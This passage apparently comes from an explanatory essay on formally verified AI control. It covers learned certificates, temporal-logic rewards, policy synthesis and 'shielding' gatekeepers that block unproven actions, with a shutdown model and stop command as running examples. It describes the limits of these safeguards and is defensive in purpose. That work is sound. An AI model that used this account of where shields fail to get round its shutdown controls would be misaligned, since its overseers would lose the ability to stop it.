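Training the controller and the certificate together directs the search towards policies that the verifier can approve. The specification can also supply the reward. Delgrange notes that learning from formulas in ordinary temporal logic is intractable in general, because a formula about all future time may depend on an event that occurs after any number of training steps. He recommends logics that give later events less weight, because a learner can then find a near-optimal policy from a limited amount of data. Deadlines and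 expiring permissions help in a similar way, because the learner doesn't have to account for the distant future.

*Synthesis* replaces learning with an algorithm that takes the model and the specification and either constructs a policy that satisfies the specification or reports that none exists. This would take an instant on the four-state shutdown model. But the usual methods need an explicit, finite model and may have to explore all of it, so the growth in the number of states limits them just as it limits model checking.

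The third approach leaves the AI as it is and uses a gatekeeper to block every action that lacks a proof. Researchers call this *shielding*. Delgrange points out that current shields and learned certificates still assume an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, assume known and differentiable dynamics, or fail to scale to large domains.

A shield can make an AI safe but block so many actions that the AI is no longer useful. If the shield can prove only five of a grid controller's 500 actions safe, the engineers might as well use the backup. Shielding restricts the AI least for the stop command, because the AI can still take any action that doesn't affect the few parts of the shutdown mechanism.
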